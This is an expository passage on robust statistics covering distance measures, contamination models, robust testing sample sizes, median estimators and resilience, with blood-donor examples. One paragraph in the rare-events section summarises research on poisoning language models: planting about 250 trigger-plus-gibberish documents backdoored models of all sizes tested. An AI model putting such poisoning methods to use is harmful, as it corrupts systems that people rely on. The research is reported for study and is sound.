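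Hellinger distance is easier to work with than TV when a sample has many independent draws. For n draws, 1 − H² is the single-draw value raised to the power n. In the new-mass example with a TV of 0.01 per draw, 100 draws give H² = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395. The two inequalities then place the TV between the samples between 0.39 and 0.80, and the true value is 0.63. For the Gaussian pair with the same TV per draw, they place it between 0.008 and 0.125, and the true value is 0.10. Many proofs therefore use Hellinger distance or KL, which adds up over independent draws, and convert to TV at the end.

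### Total variation does not measure how far mass moves

TV ignores the size of an error, so it treats the wrong ages 71 and 1980 as equally wrong. It can also be large when every error is small. If a nurse rounds heights to the nearest centimetre, each record moves by at most half a centimetre, and the Wasserstein distance is about a quarter of a centimetre. The TV distance is 1, because a height is a whole number of centimetres with probability 1 after rounding and 0 before it.

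For this reason, some authors measure error in Wasserstein distance but still measure contamination in TV. *Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) assumes an adaptive adversary who may alter a fixed fraction of the sample. It measures the learner's error in Wasserstein distance because that distance remains informative when distributions don't share outcomes and reflects how far away the outliers are. The method discards the same fraction of records, choosing those whose removal moves the sample farthest in Wasserstein distance, on the idea that these are the most damaging outliers. The proof that the method is optimal assumes that the corrupt records either lie far from the clean ones or are locally indistinguishable from them.

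The choice of loss matters less when outcomes have a limited range. Gibbs and Su show that Wasserstein distance is at most TV multiplied by the largest distance between any two outcomes. For ages between 18 and 70, a TV error of 0.01 means a Wasserstein error of at most 0.52 years. So a guarantee in TV also gives one in Wasserstein distance, but the rounding example shows that the converse is false.

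When the range is unlimited, a TV guarantee alone doesn't control Wasserstein distance, for the same reason that it doesn't control the means of unbounded quantities. We also need an assumption about the tails of p. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) assumes a bounded covariance. It lets the adversary alter a fraction η of the records arbitrarily and shift the rest by an average distance of up to ρ. Rounding the heights uses about 0.25 cm of the ρ budget and none of the η budget.

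The algorithm estimates every k-dimensional projection of the data with an error of order √(ηk) + ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. With k = 1, η = 0.05 and no shifts, √(ηk) is about 0.22 in units of the bound on the standard deviation. When every measurement is slightly noisy, the budgets η and ρ describe the problem better than TV alone, because TV would count every record as corrupt.

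### Computing the distance

Suppose each donor answers d yes/no questions, and the answers are independent. The KL divergence between two towns is then a sum of d terms, one per question, and 1 − H² is a product of d terms. Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* that TV doesn't split up by question. With 30 questions, the direct formula for TV has over a billion terms, which shows the practical effect of the #P-hardness mentioned earlier.

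We can still estimate TV roughly if we can draw outcomes from p and calculate their probabilities under both p and r. TV equals the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the larger of 0 and 1 − r(x)/p(x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so averaging 10,000 of them gives a standard error of at most 0.005. An error of that size is too large to distinguish a distance of 10⁻⁹ from 0, so researchers aim for a small relative error, such as 1% of the true distance.

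Fast algorithms already achieve this for independent questions, but mixtures are harder. In a mixture of product distributions, each donor belongs to one of k hidden subgroups, and answers are independent only within a subgroup. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a fixed number of subgroups. Its running time grows quickly with that number. For two towns with five subgroups each, the bound grows as the eighteenth power of the number of questions. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm could be polynomial in the number of subgroups too.

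Bhattacharyya and colleagues answered yes a few months later and checked their proof in the proof assistant Lean. Their algorithm goes through the questions one at a time and keeps a short weighted list of partial answer sheets, each with its probability under every subgroup. It chooses the list so that any linear combination of those probabilities has nearly the same total absolute value over the short list as over the full one. Whatever the later answers are, the difference p − r is such a combination, so the final list gives a close approximation of the distance.

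Feng and colleagues proved that computing total variation distance exactly is #P-hard even for very simple mixtures once the number of subgroups grows in proportion to d. For Bayesian networks, which describe dependence among many variables through a graph, approximating the distance to within a relative error is NP-hard, an earlier result cited in *Deterministic Approximation of the Total Variation Distance Between Spin Systems* (2026).

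These results matter most to someone who has two explicit models and wants a certified distance between them. A learner has no formula for p, and on large domains it can't use samples to estimate the TV distance between its output and p. Its guarantee comes from a proof that the output is close to p, and that proof doesn't require evaluating the distance.

### When Hellinger distance is the natural loss

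In a Gaussian location mixture, each observation is a hidden value plus standard Gaussian noise. The hidden values might be the true quality of several hundred hospitals, and the observations their noisy scores. An empirical Bayes method estimates the distribution of the hidden values from all the scores, then uses it to improve the estimate for each hospital. Jung and Gao (2026) explain in *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* that the Hellinger error of the estimated mixture directly bounds the extra error from not knowing the distribution of hidden values.

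If a fraction η of the scores is corrupt, the general inequality H² ≤ TV allows a Hellinger error of order √η, which is far worse than η. Jung and Gao proved that Gaussian mixtures do better when the hidden values lie in a bounded region. For large enough samples, the best achievable worst-case Hellinger error under additive contamination is η raised to the power 1 − c/ln ln(1/η), where c stays between two positive constants. The power approaches 1 as η shrinks, but they also showed that the c/ln ln(1/η) term is necessary, so Hellinger and total variation distance are not equivalent up to a constant factor even for these smooth distributions.

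The power of η approaches 1 extremely slowly. The constant c in the upper bound is slightly more than 2, so the power exceeds 1/2 only when η is below about 10⁻²⁴. At η = 0.01, the theorem gives nothing better than √η = 0.1. Anyone who needs a Hellinger guarantee at realistic contamination levels still has to accept the square root or find a sharper bound, whereas TV gives an error proportional to η without any such argument.

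### Rare events

A bound on TV is weak for rare events. Let r be within η of p in TV, and let A be an event with positive probability under both. Conditional on A, the probabilities of other events under p and r can differ by up to η/p(A).

To derive this, take any event B inside A, and let s be the conditional probability of B given A under r. Write A∖B for the rest of A. Expanding both sides confirms that

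p(B) − s·p(A) = (1−s)(p(B) − r(B)) + s(r(A∖B) − p(A∖B)).

Each difference on the right is at most η, and the weights 1−s and s add up to 1, so the left side is at most η. Dividing by p(A) gives the bound in one direction, and applying the same argument to A∖B gives the other.

Suppose 1% of donors are under 20, and η = 0.01. An adversary can replace all their records with under-20 records showing false blood groups, so a learner that sees only the corrupted data has no genuine information about this age group. For a group that makes up 20% of donors, the conditional error is at most 0.05. An overall error bound of 0.11 guarantees nothing about the make-up of any group that makes up 11% of donors or fewer.

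Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem. A KL error of ε still allows a divergence of up to ε/p(A) within A. Gibbs and Su describe a distance that does protect rare events, the separation distance. It is the largest value of 1 − r(x)/p(x) over all outcomes, so if it is 0.1, every event keeps at least 90% of its probability. But removing a single rare outcome raises it to 1, so no contamination budget can keep it small.

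Language models, which learn a distribution over text, provide an extreme example. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (word fragments) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so p(A) is close to zero and η/p(A) can exceed 1 even for these tiny budgets. The bound allows such a change but doesn't predict it, since 100 documents didn't work even though gibberish always followed the trigger in that data too.

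Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Later work confirms that the poisoned fraction alone doesn't determine the effect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a one-neuron model in which cutting that fraction by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger only ten times stronger if the neuron learns its own features, or 100 times stronger if it doesn't. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, while 2,500 mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced the planted behaviour 92% of the time in a single run. By contrast, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training data at random and found that the loss in average performance on clean text grew approximately as a power of the corrupted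 fraction.

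## What adding and removing probability mass does to the distance

In the age example, adding 1% of foreign records and removing the oldest 1% of donors each gave a total variation distance of exactly 0.01. Both follow from one identity for mixtures, which also applies when the added or removed records partly resemble the rest.

### Adding mass

Let r = (1−η)p + ηq. For any event E,

r(E) − p(E) = η(q(E) − p(E)).

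The largest gap on the left is therefore η times the largest gap on the right, which gives the mixing identity:

TV(p, (1−η)p + ηq) = η·TV(p, q).

Suppose 45% of blood donors are group O, 40% A, 11% B and 4% AB, and a technician leaves test entries in the database. The test entries are all marked O and make up 5% of the records. Their distribution is at total variation distance 0.55 from the donors' distribution, so the recorded distribution is at distance 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275 from the donors' distribution. The distance would reach 0.05 only if every test entry had a value that no donor has.

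Mixing two distributions with the same third one brings them closer together:

TV((1−η)p + ηq, (1−η)p′ + ηq) = (1−η)·TV(p, p′),

because the ηq terms cancel. If the same test entries make up 5% of the records in two towns at distance 0.1, the recorded distributions are 0.095 apart.

This also shows that known contamination does little harm. A bank that knows q and η can estimate r, subtract ηq and divide by 1−η. If the subtraction leaves no negative probabilities, the error grows by a factor of 1/(1−η), for example from 0.01 to about 0.0105 when η = 0.05. The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know q, and an adversary can choose a different q for each town.

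### Removing mass

Conditioning p on an event A with p(A) = 1−η deletes every outcome outside A and rescales the rest. The resulting distribution r is at distance exactly η from p. Each outcome in A becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1−η), so p exceeds r only on the deleted outcomes, which have total probability η under p and 0 under r. If the blood bank loses all its AB donors, who make up 4% of the total, the distribution of blood types among its donors moves by exactly 0.04.

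An adversary can also delete part of an outcome's mass. Suppose a hospital recruits half of the AB donors, who are 2% of all donors. If q is the distribution of the lost records, then p = (1−η)r + ηq, so the mixing identity applies with p and r swapped:

TV(p, r) = η·TV(r, q).

Here that is 0.02 × 0.98, or just under 0.02.

### Limits on the ratio r/p

If r = (1−η)p + ηq, then r(x) is at least (1−η)p(x) for every outcome x. Conversely, if r(x) is at least (1−η)p(x) for every x, then (r − (1−η)p)/η is nonnegative and sums to 1, so it is a valid q. Additive contamination is therefore equivalent to requiring that the ratio r/p be at least 1−η.

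For removal, p = (1−η)r + ηq, and by the same argument r/p is at most 1/(1−η). So r is an additive contamination of p exactly when p is a subtractive contamination of r.

The table shows what each kind of contamination can do to the share of two blood groups when η = 0.05.

| Contamination | Limit on r/p | Group O (truly 45%) | Group AB (truly 4%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding | at least 0.95 | 42.75% to 47.75% | 3.8% to 8.8% |
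| Removing | at most 1.053 | 42.1% to 47.4% | 0% to 4.2% |
| TV | none | 40% to 50% | 0% to 9% |

For a common group like O, adding and removing probability mass have nearly the same effect. For a rare group the effects are very different, because only removal can erase AB from the distribution and only addition can put mass on a blood group that doesn't exist.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows with two-outcome examples that no constant C lets addition with budget Cη reproduce every removal with budget η. The same holds with addition and removal swapped. For instance, removal with budget η can erase a group that makes up a fraction η of donors, while addition with budget Cη leaves the group with at least a fraction 1−Cη of its original share.

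### TV contamination is removal followed by addition

As mentioned earlier, removing η and then adding η produces exactly the distributions within TV distance η of p.

To see that it produces nothing further away, let c be what remains after the removal, a the removed part and b the added part. Then

p = (1−η)c + ηa and r = (1−η)c + ηb.

Subtracting gives r − p = η(b − a), so TV(p, r) = η·TV(a, b), which is at most η.

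Conversely, suppose TV(p, r) = t ≤ η. By the overlap form, p and r share a component of weight 1−t, so removing mass t from p and adding mass t elsewhere turns p into r. If t < η, the adversary can use the rest of the budget by removing mass η−t from the shared component and putting it back.

The triangle inequality gives a weaker bound of 2η, because removing η moves p by at most η and adding η moves the result by at most η. This bound counts the rescaling in both steps, even though the two rescalings cancel. Suppose a bank loses the records of its oldest 10% of donors and then gains the same number of records with impossible ages. If 20% of donors were in their thirties, that share rises to 22.2% after the loss and returns to 20% after the addition. The distance is 0.1 for each step and also 0.1 for the whole change.

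The order matters slightly. If the adversary first adds 10% and then removes genuine records equal to 10% of the mixture, foreign records make up 0.1/0.9 = 11.1% of what remains. In general, this order allows a distance of up to η/(1−η).

### When two clean distributions become indistinguishable

Let p and p′ be two possible clean distributions at distance t. If the adversary can turn either one into the same distribution r, the samples come from r in both cases, so no amount of data is enough to tell which one was clean. Whether the adversary can do this depends on t, η and the kind of contamination.

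For removal, r must be at most p/(1−η) and at most p′/(1−η) at every outcome. Since min(p, p′) sums to 1−t over all outcomes, this upper bound sums to (1−t)/(1−η). A distribution r satisfying the bound exists exactly when that sum is at least 1, i.e. when t ≤ η. In *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) use the overlap of p and p′, rescaled to sum to 1, as the common r and call it a midpoint.

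For addition, r must be at least as large as both (1−η)p and (1−η)p′ at every point. The pointwise maximum of p and p′ sums to 1+t, so this lower bound on r sums to (1−η)(1+t). Such a distribution r exists exactly when that sum is at most 1, which means t ≤ η/(1−η). *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this threshold to prove limits on what any estimator can achieve under additive contamination.

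Under TV contamination with budget η, two distributions p and p′ at distance t can be contaminated into the same distribution exactly when t ≤ 2η. The condition is necessary by the triangle inequality. It is sufficient because, by the mixing identity, the equal mixture of p and p′ is at distance t/2 ≤ η from each.

| Budget η | Removing: t up to | Adding: t up to | TV: t up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
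| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.429 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The two towns with shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for O, A and "other" are 0.1 apart in TV distance. An adversary who removes records needs a budget of 0.1 to make them identical, by deleting O donors in the first town and "other" donors in the second, which leaves (0.444, 0.333, 0.222) in both. An adversary who adds records needs a budget of 1/11, or about 0.091, to make both towns (0.455, 0.273, 0.273). With TV contamination, a budget of 0.05 is enough to make both (0.45, 0.3, 0.25).

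At η = 0.5, addition can merge any two distributions, since the adversary can simply mix each with the other in equal parts.

### Budget conventions

Papers don't all mean the same thing by a budget, particularly for removal. Zhu and colleagues define it as here, with r at most p/(1−η). So do Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, who condition on an event of probability at least 1−η. Vallinayagam and colleagues instead require r to be at most (1+ε)p, which means conditioning on an event of probability at least 1/(1+ε). To convert, use

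η = ε/(1+ε) and ε = η/(1−η).

Their ε therefore removes a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the mass, which is 9.1% for ε = 0.1 and half for ε = 1. The difference between ε and this fraction is negligible for small budgets, but it changes exact thresholds. Removal can make two distributions at total variation distance t identical when t ≤ ε/(1+ε).

Counts of records cause a similar confusion. If someone adds 500 false records to 10,000 genuine ones, the contaminated share is 500/10,500, or 4.8%, not 5%. The University of Washington notes avoid this by starting with (1−η)n genuine records and adding ηn false ones, so that η is a fraction of the final data set. For removal, η is a fraction of the original data, so a bank that loses 500 of its 10,000 records has η = 0.05.

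### How many samples it takes to tell two distributions apart

Vallinayagam and colleagues study how many samples it takes to tell p from p′ when the thresholds don't rule it out. The tester knows p and p′, and an oblivious adversary corrupts whichever is the true one. The tester must then identify the true distribution from n draws. The sample complexity is the smallest n at which the worst-case probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at most 1/10.

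The main tool is a least favourable pair, the corrupted versions of p and p′ that are hardest to tell apart. The best test for this pair does at least as well against every other corruption within the budget, so the problem reduces to distinguishing two fixed distributions. This requires on the order of 1/H² samples, where H is the Hellinger distance between them.

Huber found the least favourable pairs for additive and TV contamination in 1965, and Vallinayagam and colleagues found them for removal. Under removal, the adversary trims probability from the outcomes that point most strongly to the true source. If the source is p, it trims the outcomes with the highest ratio p/p′ until their ratios equal a cap, chosen so that the trimming uses exactly η. If the source is p′, it does the same to the outcomes with the lowest ratios.

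For the two towns with η = 0.05, the adversary cuts O from 0.5 to 0.45 in the first town and "other" from 0.3 to 0.25 in the second, then rescales both distributions. The highest ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.125 and the lowest rises from 0.67 to 0.8. The distance falls from 0.1 to 0.053, so the tester needs roughly 3.5 times as many donors as with clean data.

When p gives more than η probability to outcomes that are impossible under p′, the adversary uses its whole budget on those outcomes and still can't eliminate them.

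### The three models match after rescaling the budget

At the same η, TV contamination can require far more samples than addition or removal. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that rescaling the budget makes up the difference. Up to constant factors in the number of samples, and for any fixed δ₀ > 0:

- TV contamination with budget η needs at least as many samples as addition with budget η, and at most as many as addition with budget 2η.
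- TV contamination with budget η needs at least as many samples as removal with budget η, and at most as many as removal with budget (2+δ₀)η.
- Addition with budget η needs at least as many samples as removal with budget η, and at most as many as removal with budget (1+δ₀)η.

These results assume that η is at most a quarter of TV(p, p′), and the last two also need η to be small enough for the chosen δ₀. The factor 2 can't be reduced in general, and δ₀ can't be 0. The paper extends the comparisons to adaptive adversaries with a further small rescaling.

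The factor 2 arises because TV contamination can both add and remove probability mass. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.02 under p and 0 under p′. TV contamination can hide the difference with a budget of 0.01, by lowering the outcome's probability to 0.01 if the source is p and raising it to 0.01 if the source is p′. Addition can only raise it under p′, and removal can only lower it under p, so each needs a budget of about 0.02.

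The two-outcome examples show that one adversary cannot imitate another, so the proofs instead compare how far each adversary can cap the ratios. The result applies only to testing between two known distributions. For learning a whole class, no constant rescaling makes removal equivalent to addition, because some classes can be learned when mass is added but not when it is removed, as Ben-David and colleagues proved.

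### A small change in the budget can change everything

If a test tolerates a budget of η, a few more samples can be far from enough to make it tolerate 1.1η. Vallinayagam and colleagues show this using two distributions on three outcomes. Here is a version with blood groups.

| Group | First town | Second town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O | 0.4990 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5008 | 0.5 |
| Rare type | 0.0002 | 0 |

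If the adversary can remove 1.8 records in every 10,000, then in the first town at least one donor in about 50,000 still has the rare type, and nobody in the second town has it. A tester who looks only for the rare type needs about 115,000 donors to reduce the total error probability to 1/10.

If the budget rises to 2 in 10,000, the adversary can delete every carrier in the first town, so the tester must rely on the small difference in the shares of O and A. Once the adversary also trims O in the second town, those shares differ by only 0.0008, and the tester needs about 4.2 million donors. That is about 37 times as many as before, for a budget 11% larger.

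The jump grows as the rare type gets rarer. If its probability is 2s and the other gaps shrink in proportion, the tester needs on the order of 1/s² samples in all three models at the budget that just cancels it. Reducing the budget by s^(1+u) lowers the requirement to the order of 1/s^(1+u) for removal, for any u between 0 and 1, and to the order of 1/s^(1+2u) for addition and TV contamination, for any u between 0 and 1/2. As s shrinks, the relative change in the budget goes to zero while the ratio of the sample sizes grows without limit.

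When η is at most t/4, where t = TV(p, p′), the sample size is always between the order of 1/t and the order of 1/t², so a jump is at most quadratic. A budget change of order η² changes the sample size by at most a constant factor, because it moves each corrupted distribution by at most order η² in TV, and so by at most order η in Hellinger distance, while the least favourable pair is at least of order η apart. For removal, η² is the exact scale at which jumps stop. For addition and TV contamination, the known jumps occur for budget changes larger than about η^(3/2), and nobody knows what happens between η^(3/2) and η².

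For the same reason, Vallinayagam and colleagues think the sample size is unlikely to have a simple formula in terms of η and the two clean distributions p and q.

### Knowing η only roughly

In practice nobody knows the budget to within 10%, so a tester may know only that η lies between two values. A larger budget allows every distribution that a smaller one does, so a test designed for the upper value is valid throughout the range. However, it needs the sample size for the upper value. In the example, a tester who allows for 2 removals in 10,000 samples 4.2 million donors, even if the true figure is 1.8 in 10,000 and 115,000 donors would have been enough.

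Underestimating η is worse. Suppose the tester designs the optimal test for 1.8 removals in 10,000, but the adversary can remove 2. In a million records from the first town, the test relies on about 20 carriers appearing. None do, and the test counts their absence as strong evidence for the second town. More data strengthens this misleading evidence. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that in all three models, underestimating η by even a tiny relative amount can make the probability of one of the two mistakes tend to 1 as n grows.

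*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that when estimating a mean, it doesn't matter much whether the algorithm knows η. That makes sense, because the error allowed in estimation grows gradually with η, whereas a test's answer is either right or wrong.

A tester who doesn't trust the estimate of η can use a cruder test that doesn't need it. The tester computes the fraction of the sample in the Scheffé set S of p and p′, and chooses p if that fraction is above the midpoint of p(S) and p′(S). Contamination of any of the three kinds shifts the probability of S by at most η. If η is at most t/4, the contaminated probability of S stays on the correct side of the midpoint, at least t/4 away, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 24/t² samples are enough.

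For the two towns in the last example, t = 0.001, so this comes to 24 million donors. That is nearly six times the 4.2 million that the optimal test needs when the adversary removes 2 records in 10,000. But the guarantee holds for any budget up to 2.5 in 10,000, whether the adversary adds records, removes them or does both.

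## Turning a contamination budget into an error bound

A tester chooses between two known candidates, while a learner has to find the clean distribution p in a class that may be infinite. To isolate the error that contamination causes, first assume that the learner knows the sampled distribution r exactly, as if it had unlimited data, and that r is within total variation distance η of p.

### Between η and 2η

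Let p̂ be any member of the class within η of r. At least one exists, because p itself qualifies. By the triangle inequality,

TV(p̂, p) ≤ TV(p̂, r) + TV(r, p) ≤ 2η.

The learner can do this without knowing η by picking the member closest to r. That member is at least as close to r as p is, so it is also within η of r.

A learner that knows η and that the adversary only removed mass can do better. It picks as p̂ any member that removal could have turned into r. Removal can turn both p̂ and p into r, so by the threshold for removal they are within η of each other. The same argument gives a bound of η/(1−η) when the adversary only adds mass.

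Contamination also puts a lower bound on the error. Let p and p′ be two members of the class at distance t that the adversary can turn into the same r. The learner's output s then can't depend on which one was clean. Since TV(s, p) + TV(s, p′) is at least t, one of the two errors is at least t/2. If the learner is randomised, this still holds on every run, so for at least one of p and p′ the error is at least t/2 with probability at least 1/2. Under TV contamination, t can be as large as 2η, so no learner can guarantee an error below η if the class has two members 2η apart.

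An improper learner that knows r can reach this floor by returning r, but a proper learner may not be able to. Suppose the class consists of the two towns from earlier, which are 0.1 apart, and an adversary with η = 0.05 has replaced the true one with their equal mixture. The improper learner returns the mixture and has error 0.05 whichever town is true. The proper learner has to return one of the towns, and if it picks the wrong one, its error is 0.1.

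The learner can return r only because we assumed that it knows r. The adversary can choose an r that belongs to no learnable class, and then no fixed sample size is enough to learn it, by the lottery-ticket argument. That is why the approximation factors for finite samples are larger than the ones here.

### Which distribution is the target?

Measuring error against the sampled r instead of the clean p changes α by at most 1. Ben-David and colleagues measure error against r in their main definitions and use the name Huber robustness for the version that measures it against p. With α = 2, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, an error of 0.11 against r means an error of at most 0.16 against p.

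The extra η is sometimes real error. A learner that returns r has no error against r and up to η against p, and a learner that somehow returned p would have the reverse. But the conversion gives only an upper bound, so converting a guarantee from r to p and back again adds 2 to α even though the learner's error hasn't changed.

The right target depends on why r differs from the class. If a technician left test entries in the database, the bank wants p. If the class is all Gaussians and real heights are only roughly Gaussian, r describes the actual population, and there may be no clean p to recover. Some authors reserve "agnostic" for α = 1 and call any larger constant "semi-agnostic".

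### A learner that nobody designed to be robust

Suppose we have a learner that works on clean data, with error at most ε except with probability δ, and we know nothing else about it. We run it unchanged on contaminated data. Its probability of failing to get within ε of p is then at most

δ + nη.

By the earlier bound on the distance between two samples, the joint distribution of n contaminated draws is within 1 − (1−η)ⁿ ≤ nη of that of n clean draws in TV, so contamination can raise the learner's probability of failing by at most that much. The same coupling argument covers an adversary who sees the sample first, provided that the number of records it may change is stochastically dominated by a Binomial(n, η) variable, as in the definition that Zhu and colleagues use. They note that such an adversary leaves the sample unchanged with probability at least (1−η)ⁿ.

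The bound has no αη term, but it is useful only when η is far below 1/n. The product nη is the expected number of corrupt records, and if it is 1 or more, the bound is trivial. With 10,000 records, nη is 500 when η = 0.05 and 0.01 when η is one in a million. In the second case, a failure probability of 0.01 becomes at most 0.02. More data loosens the bound, because the adversary may corrupt each additional record.

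Some learners can have a large error after seeing a single false sample. Suppose a drum holds tickets numbered 1 to M, and we estimate M by the largest number in 1,000 draws. On clean data, the resulting distribution is typically within about 0.001 of the true one in TV. Drawing a single false ticket numbered 100M raises the error to 0.99. If one ticket in 1,000 is false, the sample contains at least one false ticket 63% of the time.

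Other learners are much more robust than the bound suggests. With four blood groups and 10,000 donors, the sample frequencies are within 0.01 of r on average, so when η = 0.05 they are within 0.06 of p on average.

### Quantities other than the whole distribution

Often we want a number, such as the average height of donors, rather than the distribution. Let θ(p) be that number. The modulus of continuity is the most that it can differ between two members of the class within a given distance of each other:

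m(t) = the largest |θ(p) − θ(p′)| over members p and p′ with TV(p, p′) ≤ t.

The adversary may use any distribution at all, but the modulus involves only members of the class, which makes it much easier to calculate.

Under TV contamination, the members within η of r are within 2η of each other, so their values of θ lie in an interval of length at most m(2η). A learner who knows r and η can report the midpoint and be off by at most m(2η)/2. No learner can guarantee a smaller error, because the adversary can turn any two members at distance up to 2η into the same distribution. Similar arguments show that the best possible error is m(η)/2 for removal and m(η/(1−η))/2 for addition.

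A learner who doesn't know η can take the member closest to r and report its θ, which is off by at most m(2η). This is minimum distance estimation. Donoho and Liu (1988) showed in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals* that its sensitivity to small amounts of contamination is at most twice the smallest possible among methods that give the right answer on clean distributions. Its breakdown point, the smallest amount of contamination that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong, is at least half the largest possible among the same methods.

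The robustness is automatic because it comes from the choice of distance alone, with no special treatment of outliers. But it covers only contamination that is small in the same distance. Donoho and Liu call it formal because realistic departures from the model may fall outside the budget. For example, rounding heights that are modeled as continuous exceeds any TV budget below 1.

The lower bound of half the modulus also requires the error to obey the triangle inequality. Zhu and colleagues give a counterexample from classification. In a version of it with η = 0.05, a rule labels records positive above some cut-off. In one clean distribution, the right cut-off is 1, and 1% of the records lie at 1.5 and 9% at 2.5. In the other, it is 3, and 9% of the records lie at 1.5 and 1% at 2.5. The remaining records lie outside this range and are the same in both. Each distribution's right cut-off is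 wrong on 10% of the other's records, so the modulus is 0.1. But a cut-off of 2 is wrong on only 1% of the records in either distribution, which is much less than half the modulus.

If f lies between 0 and B, the mean of f changes by at most B·t, so m(2η) is at most 2ηB and the best possible error is at most ηB. The average of f under r achieves this bound with no assumption about the class. For example, if testing a donation costs between €0 and €40 and η = 0.05, the error in the mean cost is at most €2.

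### The mean of a Gaussian

Heights have no such useful bound, so here the class matters. Suppose the clean distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Two such Gaussians whose means are Δ apart are at distance 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, so the largest gap between means at distance t is

m(t) = 2Φ⁻¹((1 + t)/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Half of this is the unavoidable error. For η = 0.05:

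| Contamination | Largest t the adversary can hide | Unavoidable error | For heights with standard deviation 7 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 0.05 | 0.0627 | 0.44 cm |
| Addition | 0.0526 | 0.0660 | 0.46 cm |
| TV | 0.1 | 0.1257 | 0.88 cm |

The median of r attains all three. Let μ be the clean mean and M the median of r. Under TV contamination, r has mass 1/2 below M, so p has mass between 0.45 and 0.55 there. Since p is Gaussian, M must be within Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.1257 of μ.

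Under removal, r is at most p/0.95, so each side of M has probability at least 0.475 under p, and the error is at most Φ⁻¹(0.525) = 0.0627. Under addition, r is at least 0.95p, so each side has probability at most 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 under p, and the error is at most Φ⁻¹(0.526) = 0.0660.

So the median of r is optimal for each kind of contamination, and computing it doesn't require knowing η or what the adversary did. For small η, its error is about 1.25η for either removal or addition and 2.5η for TV contamination. The mean of r is much worse. Addition can move it any distance, and even removing the tallest 5% of the distribution lowers the mean by 0.109 but the median by only 0.063.

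The median also gives a good proper learner. Shifting a unit-variance Gaussian by 0.1257 moves it by 0.0501 in TV, so the fitted Gaussian is almost as close to p as r is, and its error is about half the general bound of 2η.

If the variance is unknown too, you can estimate the standard deviation by dividing the records' median distance from their median by Φ⁻¹(3/4) ≈ 0.674. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) note in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* that with on the order of log(1/δ)/η² samples, the resulting Gaussian is within a constant times η of the clean one in TV.

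### When we know only the variance, or nothing

The median works because a Gaussian is symmetric and has plenty of mass near its centre. If we know only that the variance is at most 1, some error is unavoidable, which the University of Washington notes show with a pair of distributions. One is always 0. The other is 0 with probability 1−η and 1/√η otherwise, so its mean is √η and its variance is 1−η. Adding mass to the first distribution can produce the second. If the samples come from the second, the learner can't tell whether they are clean, with mean √η, or contaminated, with a true mean of 0. Any estimate is therefore off by at least √η/2 in one of the two cases.

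At η = 0.05, 5% of the records equal 4.47 and the mean could be either 0 or 0.224, so the worst-case error is at least 0.112. The order of growth matters more than the constant, because reducing η from 0.05 to 0.0005 divides the Gaussian error by about 100 but √η by only 10.

Without any assumption, the error can be arbitrarily large, because replacing 1/√η with any number K puts the two possible means ηK apart. For example, the learner cannot tell whether a billionaire in a sample of incomes is a typing error.

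### Resilience

We therefore need a condition on p that rules out this ambiguity. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) give one in *Resilience*. A distribution p is resilient, with parameters ρ and η, if deleting any part of it that has probability at most η and rescaling the rest moves the mean by at most ρ.

The definition mentions only deletion, yet it protects against addition as well. Zhu and colleagues make the reason explicit. Let p and p′ be two resilient distributions at distance t ≤ 2η, where each tolerates deletions of up to 2η, and let c be their common part, rescaled to sum to 1. Deleting mass t from p gives c, so the means of p and c are within ρ. Deleting mass t from p′ also gives c, so the means of p′ and c are within ρ. Hence

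|mean of p − mean of p′| ≤ 2ρ.

So m(2η) is at most 2ρ, and a learner who knows r can estimate the mean to within 2ρ by taking the mean of any resilient distribution within η of r. An adversary can add mass arbitrarily far away, but a resilient distribution can include that mass only if it is too small, or too close, to move the mean much.

The argument also works on a finite sample. A set of 9,500 records is resilient here if removing up to 500 of them, or 5.26%, moves its mean by at most ρ. Suppose the 9,500 genuine records are resilient and an adversary adds 500 more. The learner searches the 10,000 records for any resilient set of 9,500 and reports its mean. That set shares at least 9,000 records with the genuine one, so removing at most 500 records from either leaves only the shared records. Both means are therefore within ρ of the mean of the shared records, and the learner's answer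 is within 2ρ of the genuine mean. The search is infeasible for large samples because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the sample size. The argument shows that the data are enough to achieve this error, but not that an efficient algorithm can.

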